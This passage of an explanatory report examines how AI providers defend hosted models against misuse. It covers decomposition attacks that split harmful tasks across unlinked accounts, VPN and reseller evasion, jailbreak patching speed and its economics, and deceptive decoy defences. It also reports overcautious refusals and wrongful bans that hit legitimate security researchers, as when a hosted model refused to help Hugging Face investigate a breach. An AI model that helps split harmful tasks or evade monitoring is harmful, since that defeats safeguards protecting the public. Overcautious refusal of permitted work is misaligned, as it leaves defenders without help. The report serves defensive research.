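A provider can also fail to record what passes through its own servers. Constantin reports that the setting that turned off biology filters for 133 million exchanges with Anthropic's contractors also turned off the logging of flags. But Anthropic still had the transcripts, and it later used Claude Sonnet 5 to read every message the contractors had sent. The model rated 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attack exercises. Staff read those 62 and a sample of the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

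That review suggests that rechecking old traffic need not take much staff time, since a model reduced an enormous archive to an amount that a few people could read in a day or two, but it was possible only because Anthropic had kept everything. The more a provider stores, the more it can recheck later with a better monitor, and the more private material it holds about people who have done nothing wrong. Brown and colleagues' method needs only 30 requests per user, which is easier to defend on privacy grounds, but it would lose any request that seemed innocent on arrival and became suspicious only in light of later knowledge. Anthropic now considers some data retention necessary for offering advanced biology help safely, so customers who want that help would have to give up some privacy.

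## Linking requests to a person and limiting who may ask

A provider can judge requests together only if it knows they came from the same person, however much traffic it stores. Brown and colleagues assume the provider knows this, since their monitor examines the most suspicious requests in a user's history. Someone who spreads the same requests across ten accounts leaves ten short histories, each of which may look innocent. Providers therefore try to link accounts, check identities, exclude some regions and reserve certain abilities for approved customers.

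Linking requests to an account matters more when attackers split a harmful task into parts, because the individual parts rarely reveal the attacker's purpose. In Brown and colleagues' test, GPT-5 refused nearly all the harmful biology questions but answered 48 percent of their parts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 42 percent of the parts. Brown and colleagues also cite fraudsters who used language models to apply for remote jobs under false identities. The fraudsters asked for help with cover letters and interview questions, as any applicant might, so the provider could recognise the scheme only by looking across many users' conversations.

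### Two situations that leave the same log

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies a provider that cannot tell which accounts belong to the attacker. Suppose a harmful program needs parts A, B and C, each of which is also useful in ordinary software, and three accounts ask for one part each. The accounts might belong to one person, who combines the answers on a private computer, or to three strangers. The provider's log is identical in both cases, so any rule the provider applies to it gives the same result, even though only the first case is an attack.

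To learn who will combine the answers, the provider needs information from a source other than the requests, such as proof that one person opened two of the accounts. Better analysis of the log can't supply this, because a classifier's score, a summary of past requests and the model's internal activations all derive from the same requests, so they too are the same in both worlds. Better probes and exchange classifiers can still show more accurately what a request is for.

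A provider that cannot tell whether one person or several strangers requested the three parts has to block at least one part every time to be safe, so it will sometimes refuse people who have done nothing wrong.

### How many harmless requests the defender has to block

Sun and colleagues calculated the cost for an ideal defender with unlimited computing power, who remembers every past request and knows exactly which part each one is for and which account sent it. Harmless users request the same parts as the attacker, and the log doesn't show which requests are the attacker's. The attacker gets one attempt at each part.

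Blocking a single part is enough to stop a task, so the defender should choose the part that the fewest harmless users want. For part i of task h, let c_hi be the number of harmless requests that compete with the attacker's one request. Then d_h is the smallest c_hi among the parts of task h, and D is the sum of d_h over all the tasks the provider wants to protect. If the provider is willing to block B harmless requests on average during an attack, the lowest attack success rate (ASR) it can guarantee for every task is

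ASR = max(0, 1 − B/D)

Suppose a provider protects against one task whose three parts receive 10, 5 and 2 harmless requests. Blocking everyone who asks for the third part stops the attack and turns away two harmless users, so D = 2. A provider that will accept only 0.2 wrongful refusals on average can block that part only 10 percent of the time, chosen at random, and the attack succeeds the other 90 percent.

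A second formula allows for retries. Both the attacker and harmless users may now try up to R times for each part if the provider keeps blocking them. Let β be the share of harmless requests for these parts, including retries, that the provider blocks. Let d be the share of harmless demand that falls on the least wanted part of each task, counting each user's need once however often they retry. The lowest possible success rate is then

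ASR = max(0, 1 − β / (d[R − (R − 1)β]))

Sun and colleagues' main test used 91 tasks with 365 parts in total. If harmless users want every part equally often, d = 91/365, or about 0.249. A provider that blocks 1 percent of harmless requests for these parts then faces a success rate of

1 − 0.01/0.249 ≈ 96.0 percent for R = 1

1 − 0.01/(0.249 × 4.96) ≈ 99.2 percent for R = 5

Rearranging the formula also gives the price of stopping every attack:

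| Attempts per part (R) | Attacks that succeed if the provider blocks 1% of harmless requests for the parts | Share it must block to stop every attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.0% | 24.9% |
| 2 | 98.0% | 39.9% |
| 5 | 99.2% | 62.4% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 84.2% |

The increase with R comes from how the formula counts blocked requests. To stop an attacker who tries five times, the provider also has to block all five attempts by each harmless user who wants the same part, and β counts every blocked attempt. Sun and colleagues give another version that counts each harmless user once. If f is the share of users whose every attempt fails, the bound is 1 − f/d for any value of R. At f = 1 percent it stays at 96 percent, which is still close to having no defence.

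The 1 percent limit applies only to requests for the sensitive parts, though, and these may be a tiny share of all traffic. If one harmless request in 1,000 asks for such a part, blocking 24.9 percent of those requests affects about 0.025 percent of traffic, half the refusal rate Anthropic measured for its classifiers on Claude Sonnet 4.5. A provider might accept that in virology, where few customers need the parts, though nearly all the refusals would fall on the same small profession. It would be much harder to accept in programming, where thousands of developers may ask every day for something that can also be part of an attack. In both cases the provider has to know in advance which tasks it is protecting against.

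### When legitimate users are easy to recognise

The result is much better if harmless users have stable accounts with a history of asking for the same parts. The provider can then serve those accounts and block newcomers. Suppose that this rule, when it is always on, blocks a share d_new of the harmless requests for the parts. If the provider switches it on at random for a share λ of attacks, and each attacker uses new accounts and makes one attempt, then

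β = λ · d_new and ASR = 1 − λ

In the test data, d_new was about 0.8 percent when all the harmless requests for a part came from one recognisable group, so the provider could leave the rule on permanently and stop every one-attempt attack without exceeding the 1 percent limit. When every harmless request came from a new account, d_new was 17.5 percent, so the provider could apply the rule only about 6 percent of the time, and 94 percent of attacks would succeed.

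Sun and colleagues also tried hundreds of random arrangements between these extremes. With the 1 percent limit, the median success rate was 80 percent for one attempt and almost 99 percent for sixteen. If the limit counts every blocked retry, then even in the most favourable arrangement the success rate rose from zero for one attempt to 37 percent for two and 92 percent for sixteen.

### Ten policies against 91 tasks

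To compare actual monitors with the ideal defender, Sun and colleagues built harmful programming tasks and ran them only in an isolated test environment. Two commercial models refused every complete task. As in Brown and colleagues' test, a weaker local model couldn't do the tasks alone but could split them up and combine a hosted model's answers. Of 491 candidate tasks, 262 met all these conditions, and 91 of those had at least ten harmless requests for every part. These 91 tasks had 365 parts, with 11,393 harmless requests in total. Another 1.5 million requests, mostly from real chatbot conversations, represented unrelated traffic.

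The test compared ten policies. One did nothing, two judged each request alone, and six kept a history, such as a running summary or a list of the parts already supplied. The tenth had an exact list of the part sought in each request, which no real provider would have. Each policy could block at most 1 percent of the harmless requests for the parts and 0.5 percent of unrelated traffic.

None of the policies stopped the attacks within those limits, and the best realistic one that stayed within them still let 97.6 percent succeed. The policy with the exact list stopped every attack when it kept one record for all customers, but it blocked 22 percent of the harmless requests for the same parts. With a separate record for each account, it blocked no harmless requests, but it also stopped no attacks because the attacker used new accounts. When the task types were new to the defenders and harmless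 requests for the parts were most common, every policy within the limits let at least 99 percent of attacks succeed on one attempt and all of them on two.

A comparison policy with information about who combined the answers stopped every attack and blocked no harmless requests. The monitors' main problem was therefore a lack of information about who was asking. Most already distinguished requests for sensitive parts from unrelated traffic very well, with an AUC of about 0.97 to 0.99.

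The attacker also learned from retries which requests got through, while the provider didn't learn whether the requests it blocked came from attackers or legitimate users. A simulated attacker that adjusted its approach based on what got through succeeded 99.4 percent of the time, compared with 47.2 percent for one that never adjusted.

The experiment is good evidence of what happens when attackers are indistinguishable from other users, but not of how often this happens. Sun and colleagues generated the harmless requests as variations on the attacker's requests, then rotated which one counted as the attacker's, so that wording could not identify the attacker. Real customers who want the same part might ask for it differently, or alongside other work that explains why they need it.

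The harmless requests in the test all happened to begin with the same 162 characters of template text, and several monitors could use this to tell them from the attacker's requests almost perfectly. Once the researchers deleted the template, the monitors did about as well as guessing.

The ratio of harmless requests to attack requests also matters. On the unseen task types, when each part had only about one harmless request for every attack request, the best policy within the limits cut the success rate to 40 percent for one attempt, though the rate was 84 percent for five. The monitors that used a language model as a judge used a small one. A larger model might recognise parts better, but even the policy with perfect recognition failed.

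### Ways to restore the defence

Sun and colleagues present their result as conditional and name several measures that would escape it:

- The provider can link accounts reliably, for example through payment records, reputation or credentials that reveal little else about the customer.
- It can make new identities and repeated attempts expensive.
- It can control how people use the answers, for example by running generated programs in a restricted environment or limiting its tools to systems the customer has permission to test.

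Imperfect linkage can still be useful against a long project. Suppose a task has four parts, about the average in the experiment, and the attacker sends each through a different account. If the provider has an independent 50 percent chance of connecting each account to the attacker, it sees the complete task with probability 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent. That is slightly better than the 5 percent catch rate in Greenblatt and Shlegeris's calculation. An attacker who needs 100 such tasks therefore has a 99.8 percent chance of exposing at least one in full. This assumes that the monitor recognises complete tasks and that the chances of connecting each account are independent. An attacker who has found a way to keep all accounts unconnected would stay hidden throughout.

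Charging for identities also works better against long projects than against single tasks. If a new identity costs an attacker $50 (an invented price) and the attacker requests only one part through each account, a four-part task costs $200. At that rate, 100 such tasks cost $20,000, which is most of the budget of the novices in Clymer and colleagues' safety case. But if the attacker can safely request ten parts through each account, the 100 tasks cost $2,000.

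### How providers connect accounts in practice

Attackers already spread their work over many accounts. Cybersecurity Help's *OpenAI bans accounts linked to Russian and Chinese threat actors* describes a Russian-speaking group that used each ChatGPT account for a single session, made a small improvement to its malware and abandoned the account. OpenAI, which calls the operation ScopeCreep, writes that it still detected the group and banned every account associated with the activity. The group may have had other accounts that OpenAI did not find, but the case shows that accounts meant to be separate can sometimes be linked.

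Some of the most useful clues come from outside the conversations. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a case of phishing (sending deceptive messages to steal information) in which at least one email address used to open a ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent the phishing messages. In a separate case, WhatsApp tipped OpenAI off about a scam operation in Cambodia. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*, OpenAI banned the group's accounts and made it harder for the group to open new ones. Under the two-worlds argument, defenders need this kind of evidence because further analysis of the chats could not replace it.

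Regional limits are much weaker, because a VPN, which hides where a user is connecting from, gets round a simple location check. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes accounts that probably originated in China and used VPNs to reach ChatGPT. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in Russia, but its *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that promoted a supposed research institute. Bitdefender adds that the operators used VPNs and had ChatGPT remove signs of Russian from their English text.

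Even after a provider identifies an account, a regional rule can give it a simple reason for a ban when the user's intent is unclear, as in Anthropic's case of the researcher with the catalogue of venom toxins. But these examples don't show how many people get around regional limits unnoticed.

### Verified accounts in the wrong hands

An identity check establishes who opened an account, but someone else may be using the account. Attackers can steal the owner's key, as in the hacking campaign against European parties, and owners can share or resell their access.

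Resale happens on a large scale. In September 2026, three US agencies (the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA) warned about companies that used the answers of American models to improve their own. They said the companies had made millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the companies spread the traffic over many accounts and sent some of it through grey-market resellers known as "transfer stations". The warning was about copying models, not weapons or hacking, but a reseller that doesn't vet its customers could also serve other kinds of attacker.

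Resale mixes unrelated customers in one account, as in Anthropic's biology cases, and also lets one attacker appear as several customers by buying from several resellers. Verifying the reseller's identity solves neither problem. The provider could require resellers to verify their customers and attach a lasting identifier to each customer's requests, but it would then depend on the resellers' honesty.

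According to the Vietnamese outlet Kiến Thức, OpenAI can disable a ChatGPT account if the owner shares it or its keys against the rules, or fails to complete an identity check on request. Enforcing such rules can mistakenly flag legitimate users. In *Possible False Positive Detection During a Codex Development Workflow*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer asks whether working on several devices through remote-desktop software could look like account sharing. The two patterns could plausibly look alike, but nobody has confirmed that they did in this case.

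A provider also learns little about users' intent by verifying their identities. The users in Anthropic's five biology cases were working scientists, who could presumably have proved their identities and employment. For people like them, an identity check is useful because it lets the provider keep one history for each person and make a ban last.

### Staged access to cyber abilities

OpenAI has several levels of access for cybersecurity work. Since February 2026, its Trusted Access for Cyber programme has reduced refusals for verified defenders doing work such as malware analysis, according to a Vietnamese news report (CafeF, *Chuyên gia bảo mật bị OpenAI khóa tài khoản "oan"*). In August, OpenAI divided another programme, Daybreak, into two tiers (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*), called Blue and Red (TechRadar, *OpenAI extends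 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*). Red customers get GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model for authorised research on security flaws.

Admission makes a big difference to what a researcher can do. In OpenAI's own test, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95 percent of advanced security requests, while the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent. CafeF reports that applying doesn't guarantee admission.

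Access to GPT-6 Astra's full cyber abilities is narrower still. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the first testers were people and organisations responsible for protecting critical infrastructure. They include the US government and companies from the trusted access programme, but OpenAI declined to name them, so outsiders can't judge how it chose. OpenAI also regards defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue, which gives it a reason to admit more customers. Each new customer adds staff who might misuse the model and keys that a thief might steal.

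When a classifier flags a biology request to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic has Opus 5 answer it, regardless of who the customer is. Biologists don't need to apply for access, but they may keep getting weaker answers to legitimate questions. Security researchers whom OpenAI has approved avoid most of that trouble, but those it turns down have few options. The two companies' approaches overlap, since OpenAI also runs classifiers on Astra and Anthropic also considers vetting necessary for advanced biology help.

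A programme of approved customers creates the favourable case in Sun and colleagues' analysis, because much of the legitimate demand for sensitive parts comes from accounts the provider recognises. How well it works depends on how many legitimate users join. In the earlier example with 91 tasks and 365 parts, the provider could supply the least wanted part of each task only to members. If non-members make a share u of the harmless requests for those parts, the rule blocks 0.249u of all harmless requests for the 365 parts. To keep this below 1 percent, u can be at most 4 percent, so members must make at least 96 percent of the harmless requests for the restricted parts. If members make half of them, the provider can enforce the rule about 8 percent of the time within that limit, and attackers outside the programme succeed the other 92 percent of the time.

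A small group of infrastructure companies probably does nowhere near 96 percent of legitimate security work. Independent researchers, students and small software teams also test systems for flaws, often without an employer who can vouch for them. If OpenAI reserves an ability for a small group, it has to refuse many of these people. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might mistakenly flag legitimate activity.

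### Defenders whom the safeguards block

The most serious reported example came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's security staff asked a hosted AI model to help investigate. Milner and Weinberger write in *AI defenders are fighting under rules their attackers don't have* that the model refused because the commands and malware looked too much like instructions for an attack. The staff switched to an open model on their own computers and reconstructed more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions within hours.

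Milner and Weinberger work for a security company and were writing an opinion piece, so they are not neutral about what businesses should buy. But they describe a real difficulty. Defenders have to examine the same material that attackers write, and often their requests differ only in who is asking and with whose permission. A trusted access programme can supply that information, but only if the defenders enrol before an attack starts.

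A refusal slows a researcher down, whereas a ban can also take away their money, saved work and access to the tool. In October 2026, people who used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to study software on their own devices began to report bans for "Cyber Abuse". VPNLab.io's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026), which relays reporting by 404 Media, dates the first of these reports to October 12. It adds that Claude users had reported refusals but not bans.

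The best-documented case involves a security researcher who posts as log4j. The researcher had published posts about taking control of their own Samsung television to find out what data it collected. About two days later, on October 23, OpenAI disabled the researcher's account. According to CafeF, the notice gave only the label "Cyber Abuse", and log4j lost about $500 and some saved usage allowances. The researcher denied using OpenAI's tools to look for or exploit security flaws.

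Three days after the ban, OpenAI engineer Tarun Gogineni wrote that the blocks were largely accidental, that Codex did not prohibit reverse engineering (taking finished software apart to learn how it works) and that a fix was on the way. On November 3, log4j posted an email in which OpenAI apologised and said it had "incorrectly deactivated" the account. *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the company restored access after 11 days and that the email did not mention reverse engineering.

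The apology confirms that the ban was wrong but does not explain what caused it. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* notes that there is no evidence that work on televisions triggered the restrictions. As of October 28, OpenAI had not identified the activity it had flagged.

Other customers tell similar, unverified stories. In *Codex "Cyber Abuse" False Positive*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer says that OpenAI closed a paid account in June 2026 after the developer's team tested its own app for weaknesses, then rejected the appeal. *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, another post there, describes building a tool to export account records from the poster's own service. CafeF mentions one user whose appeal failed in less than an hour and another who said that repeated appeals had restored an account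 in about 20 minutes. OpenAI has not published how many such bans it issues or later reverses, so these stories can't show how common the mistakes are.

Even a low error rate can produce more wrongful bans than correct ones. Suppose a provider has a million customers, ten of whom are attackers. A rule that catches nine of the ten and wrongly bans one harmless customer in 10,000 produces 109 bans, of which 100 are mistakes. Greenblatt and Shlegeris's plan to ban people permanently for attempted jailbreaks would need a much lower error rate or careful human review before each ban.

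Linking accounts to people more reliably makes these mistakes more damaging. If accounts are easy to replace, a wrongly banned customer can open another, but so can an attacker. Once the provider ties accounts to passports, a mistaken ban can shut a researcher out of the service. Some researchers may leave before they are banned. Matt Brown, a security consultant, told IBTimes UK that such restrictions were encouraging him to invest in his own hardware and other models. He used an open-weight model to find hidden commands in a gas monitor attached to his propane tank. When people like him leave, the provider also loses some of the stable, legitimate customers whose requests make a newcomer's easier to notice.

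A good appeals process would reduce the harm, but a customer can't easily contest a two-word label. A detailed explanation would help an innocent customer respond, but it would also tell an attacker which activity the monitors had noticed. The provider could partly solve this problem by giving full reasons only to customers who have verified their identity, because those customers would find it harder to use what they learned on a second account.

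## Updating defences after release and keeping them secret

Banning a customer who used a jailbreak does not stop anyone else who knows it from using it. To stop the jailbreak itself, the provider has to change its safeguards. The designers of the image-classifier defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke could not do this, so the attacker had the last move. A provider can repair its safeguards after every successful attack, and the attacker can then attack the repair. The outcome therefore depends on how long a jailbreak works before the provider fixes it and how much an attacker can get in that time.

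### Building a repair from one example

The provider first has to notice an attack, perhaps in its own traffic, through a bounty programme or on a public forum. It then uses a language model to write many variants of the attack, because a safeguard trained on one example may learn only that example's wording. The provider retrains a classifier on the variants, checks that the new version doesn't refuse too many harmless requests, and deploys it.

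Detecting attacks includes checking whether reported ones are real. SecurityWeek reports on a researcher's claim to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5. Anthropic concluded that some of the researcher's examples had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information already available to the public. It also searched recent usage for signs that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to produce dangerous content, and said it found none. Only the provider can make that search, so outsiders cannot verify the result.

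*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a provider could repair its safeguards after seeing very few attacks. The tests used six known families of jailbreak and three language models, each protected by a classifier that checked requests. The repair started from as little as one successful attack from each family, and a language model wrote up to 1,000 imitations of it aimed at other harmful requests. The researchers then tried new attacks from the same families. To represent attackers adapting to the repair, they also tried a modified version of each family that had not been used in the repair.

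Of the five repair methods compared, retraining the classifier worked best. With one example per family, it cut the attack success rate by 99.6 percent for the original families and 93.6 percent for the modified ones. Automatically written text filters also did well against the original families, but lost much more of their effect than the classifier did against the modified ones. When the classifier was retrained without the imitations, attacks succeeded 12 percent of the time across both kinds of test, compared with about 1.3 percent when it was trained on the full set.

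The repair caused few extra refusals on a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. But the retrained classifier had learned from harmless conversations in the same collection, so it might make more mistakes on other traffic. Repairs can also do damage close to the original problem. *PatchBench* (2026), a benchmark for repairs to a model's internal activations, provides verified jailbreak failures so that researchers can check for damage near them.

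The 93.6 percent figure is less reassuring when attackers can retry. If a jailbreak used to work 60 percent of the time, the modified version would still work about 4 percent of the time, or about once in 26 attempts. The repair is therefore most useful if the failed attempts get the attacker banned.

The test also made the provider's job easier in two ways. Peng and colleagues assumed the provider could recognise a successful jailbreak after sending the answer, which is often the hardest part. They also prepared the modified attacks in advance, whereas a real attacker could experiment on the repaired system. They warned that someone who knew how the repair worked might design an attack against it.

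### How long repairs take

Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks*, describe how the technology company Cisco updates the safeguards it sells to businesses. Every night, software collects new research papers and security reports and gives each reported threat a priority score from 0 to 5:

P = (T + 0.5M + S + 0.5E) / 3

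T rates the attack technique, M rates the models it affects, and S rates the credibility of the source. E combines how easily an attacker could use the technique with how readily Cisco could build a defence. Analysts look at the highest scores first. A jailbreak that its discoverer keeps private is not scored, so Cisco has to find it in customers' traffic, which it can read only with their permission.

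For an urgent threat, Cisco writes a signature, a rule that blocks text matching a pattern. It can test a signature quickly against stored prompts, but an attacker may be able to avoid the pattern by rewording the attack. Retraining a detector gives broader protection but takes "several days to weeks", mainly because the new version might start blocking customers' ordinary work. Cisco first runs the new version in shadow mode, where it judges live traffic without blocking anything. It then moves customers over gradually and keeps the old version available in case of problems. Swanda and colleagues report how long these updates take but give no figures for how many attacks they stop.

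Anthropic repaired a safeguard under much more pressure in June 2026. It released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. Amazon researchers found a technique that got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On June 12, after learning of their report, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 for everyone. It then trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and the model was available again the next day.

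Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The benefit may have been small, since the company found that several weaker models could produce the same results as Fable 5. The 99 percent figure covers only the technique in Amazon's report, and Anthropic gave no figure for modified versions. In Peng and colleagues' test, repairs did worse against modified versions of attacks.

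The three weeks between release and return are a poor measure of how long the jailbreak lasted, because nobody could use the model for most of that time. Switching a model off is the fastest update a provider can make, but also the most disruptive.

Ordinary software often takes much longer to fix. *CVE Breadcrumbs* (2025) found a median of 117 days between the public disclosure of a flaw in Apache's open-source libraries and the first release without it. The fix then has to reach users. According to *Aftershock* (2026), monthly releases of the Android kernel took a median of 21.5 days to include a fix that already existed for Linux, and in eight cases involving Google's Pixel phones the median was 181 days. A hosted model avoids only the delay in delivering a fix. The fix still has to be developed, and Anthropic notes that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks.

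There is little public evidence on how long jailbreaks last on hosted models. Failure First, a website that includes a history of jailbreaking, cites a study by Shen and colleagues of prompts collected from 131 online communities in late 2022 and 2023. In that study, the earliest effective jailbreaks persisted for more than 240 days. The evidence is old, and people can keep sharing a prompt after it stops working.

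More recent figures are hard to get because the public can't see how quickly companies respond to reports, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) complain in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Barton-Cooper says he emailed a universal jailbreak to xAI, now SpaceXAI, in October 2025 and received only an automated reply. A provider's ability to update quickly doesn't help if nobody reads the report.

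### When a shorter life makes an attack unprofitable

Suppose a jailbreak costs C to find and gives the attacker v of value for each day it works. If it lasts L days, the attacker's profit is vL − C, so the attack pays only if

L > C/v

The table's two costs, $14,000 for a well-defended model and $300 for a weaker one, are based on the estimates in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. The income of $700 a day is invented.

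| Cost of finding the jailbreak | Days needed to break even | Profit if it lasts 30 days | Profit if it lasts 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| $14,000 | 20 | $7,000 | −$3,500 |
| $300 | 0.4 | $20,700 | $10,200 |

Halving the time the expensive jailbreak works turns the attacker's profit into a loss. The cheap one would still make money, and the provider would have to fix it within about ten hours to make it unprofitable. Quick updates therefore help a provider more when its safeguards are already hard to break.

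Sharing a jailbreak raises its total value to attackers without adding to the work of finding it. But more users create more traffic for the provider to notice, so sharing may also shorten the time the jailbreak works.

The calculation covers one jailbreak, but an attacker can look for another after each repair. If each search takes S hours and the provider takes L hours to notice and fix each new jailbreak, the attacker has a working jailbreak L/(L + S) of the time. Davies's team at the UK AI Security Institute needed about seven hours to break one well-defended model. The table compares that with a hypothetical search time of 30 days, assuming the attacker searches around the clock and takes equally long after every repair.

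| Time to notice and fix | Share of time with a working jailbreak if the search takes 7 hours | Share if the search takes 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 99% | 50% |
| 7 days | 96% | 19% |
| 1 day | 77% | 3% |
| 1 hour | 13% | 0.1% |

A provider that fixes every jailbreak within a day is in a strong position if a team needs a month to find a new one, but if the team needs only seven hours, the provider's safeguard is still broken most of the time.

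An attacker with spare jailbreaks doesn't have to wait after a repair. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that automated testing found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. Blocking one achieves little unless the repair also blocks the others, as it might if they share a component. This is a good reason to train on many variants of an attack, as Peng and colleagues did, and to test the repair on variants left out of training.

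### When one day is enough

In the break-even model, an attacker earns the same amount every day, which might be realistic for a fraud business. Someone planning a single attack may instead need only a fixed set of answers. If they can get them all in one day, cutting the jailbreak's life from 30 days to 15 makes no difference. A group as fast as the GTG-1002 hackers would need far less than a day, but a repair after a few days could have interrupted the bird-flu researcher's weeks of planning with Claude.

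Peng and colleagues accept that rapid response alone may be inadequate if a single answer can directly cause serious harm. They also point out that its success depends largely on who uses a jailbreak first. If most people who find one report it, or use it for something minor such as making the model swear, the provider may be able to repair the safeguard before anyone asks for help with a weapon. An attacker who tells nobody and asks only the questions they need answered gives the provider no such warning.

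A patch also can't take back answers the provider has already given, which the attacker may have saved. But the provider can run the new classifier over stored traffic to find out who used the jailbreak earlier and what they learned, except where it has agreed not to store a customer's exchanges. It might then be able to ban those users or report them to the police in time to prevent harm.

### Silent updates

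A public software patch can help attackers, because they may find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new. *PoCEvolve* (2026) examined 26,803 known flaws whose fixes were on GitHub. In 97.1 percent of cases, the fix appeared before the public description of the flaw, by a median of 18 days. An attacker who studies the fix during that time may understand the flaw before most users know they need to update.

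A provider can change a safeguard without publishing anything. The attacker sees only that a jailbreak has stopped working, which might be due to an update, random variation in the model's answers, or extra checks on the attacker's account. Finding out which takes more attempts, but this is a minor obstacle if the provider doesn't act on failed ones.

How much a provider gains from secrecy depends on what it hides. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, studied the simplest secret, which is whether a model has a defence at all. They tested nine attacks on 181 image classifiers, about half of them defended. The attacker prepared each altered picture on a surrogate model and had to choose between a defended surrogate and an undefended one. These are the average shares of pictures misclassified on CIFAR-10,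 a standard collection of small photographs:

| Attacker's surrogate | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 77.4% | 14.8% |
| Defended | 25.3% | 20.4% |

Attacks work better when the attacker's surrogate model matches the target, including in whether it is defended. The attacker can assume the target has a defence without being told, because the defender makes fewer errors with one whether or not the surrogate is defended.

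The choice was less clear for some individual attacks. Fenaux and colleagues therefore compared a game in which both sides choose at once with one in which the attacker already knows the defender's choice. Knowing the defence gained the attacker an average of 0.46 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.33 on ImageNet, a larger image dataset. They conclude that hiding the defence benefits the defender, but a gain this small is a weak reason for secrecy. Large AI companies also already announce that they have safeguards. Hiding the details of a particular classifier may help more, though the study didn't test this.

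In July 2026, Anthropic published some of those details, listing the kinds of cybersecurity request that Fable 5's classifiers should block and allow, with examples. The list helps security staff work out what they can use the model for. Attackers can also learn from it which requests they would need to disguise, though not how to disguise them successfully.

Anthropic is more secretive about the jailbreaks themselves. Its draft severity scale scores each one on how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works for, how easy it is to use and how easily an attacker could obtain it. A jailbreak that a trusted researcher keeps confidential can score zero on the last measure. That score seems reasonable while the provider prepares a fix, but someone else may find the same weakness independently. Anthropic can also raise a rating when a jailbreak would take a long time to fix.

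### Misleading the attacker

As well as keeping its defences secret, a provider can give attackers false information. In *Whetstones*, Luo (2026) argues that this is one of three built-in advantages defenders have over adaptive attackers. The preprint studies malware, not jailbreaks. In an isolated network, Luo ran malicious programs that changed from one generation to the next and a detector that searched for them and shut them down.

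The first claimed advantage is that the defender has more data. Luo's detector could train repeatedly on 884,000 recorded events, while each malware variant yielded only one result from a ten-minute live trial. Luo estimates the difference at a factor of 10,000 to 100,000. It is probably smaller for hosted models, where attackers can experiment quickly and cheaply using an automated attack like the UK AI Security Institute's, unless they lose accounts when attempts fail.

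Luo also points out that the defender controls part of the feedback the attacker learns from. A defender could let malware appear to succeed, so that its designers keep improving the wrong features. Similarly, the provider of a hosted model could give a suspected attacker a convincing but useless answer. An automated search that scored each query by whether the classifier blocked it would then count failed attempts as successes. Luo argues that deception would strengthen the defence but did not test this.

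The third advantage is that each new version of a detector makes some of what the attacker has learned obsolete. Luo therefore recommends frequent small updates, even if each one barely improves detection. In the break-even model, such updates help if they force the attacker to incur most of C again. They help much less if a small change to the old jailbreak gets past the new version.

Luo's experiment only partly supports the paper's conclusion that self-evolving malware "loses before it trains". In the fourth generation, one variant survived all three of its runs, completed its tasks and escaped detection. Luo also acknowledges that human experts can avoid the data disadvantage by working out what might succeed before they try it. Many of the best jailbreaks have come from such experts.

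In *Let Them Steal*, Dai and Dong (2026) tested deception as a defence against people who copy a hosted model by training another model on its answers. When a user's queries look like copying, the system adds a remark to its answer that mentions an obscure topic, such as an obsolete medical theory. Copying software that bases its next questions on earlier answers then follows the decoy into a network of 1,500 such topics. The information it collects there is true but almost useless for training the copy.

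After 500 queries, the copies agreed with the original model on an average of 37.8 percent of test questions, compared with 44.0 percent without the decoys. The detector flagged none of 8,242 harmless queries, though these were benchmark questions, not real customer traffic. The effect nearly disappeared when the attacker split the queries across sessions. On one medical test, it fell from 8.2 percentage points to 1.1 with 20 sessions, within the experiment's margin of error. Dai and Dong suggest tracking suspicion across sessions or accounts, but this would again require linking accounts reliably.

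Decoys would be riskier as a defence against weapons-related jailbreaks. When Dai and Dong's system flags a customer by mistake, the customer gets an irrelevant but accurate remark. A decoy answer to a dangerous chemistry question would probably have to be false, and a legitimate chemist who relied on it could get hurt. Customers may also object to milder deception, as Anthropic found when it planned to secretly give worse answers to some language model developers.

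### Who checks a secret defence

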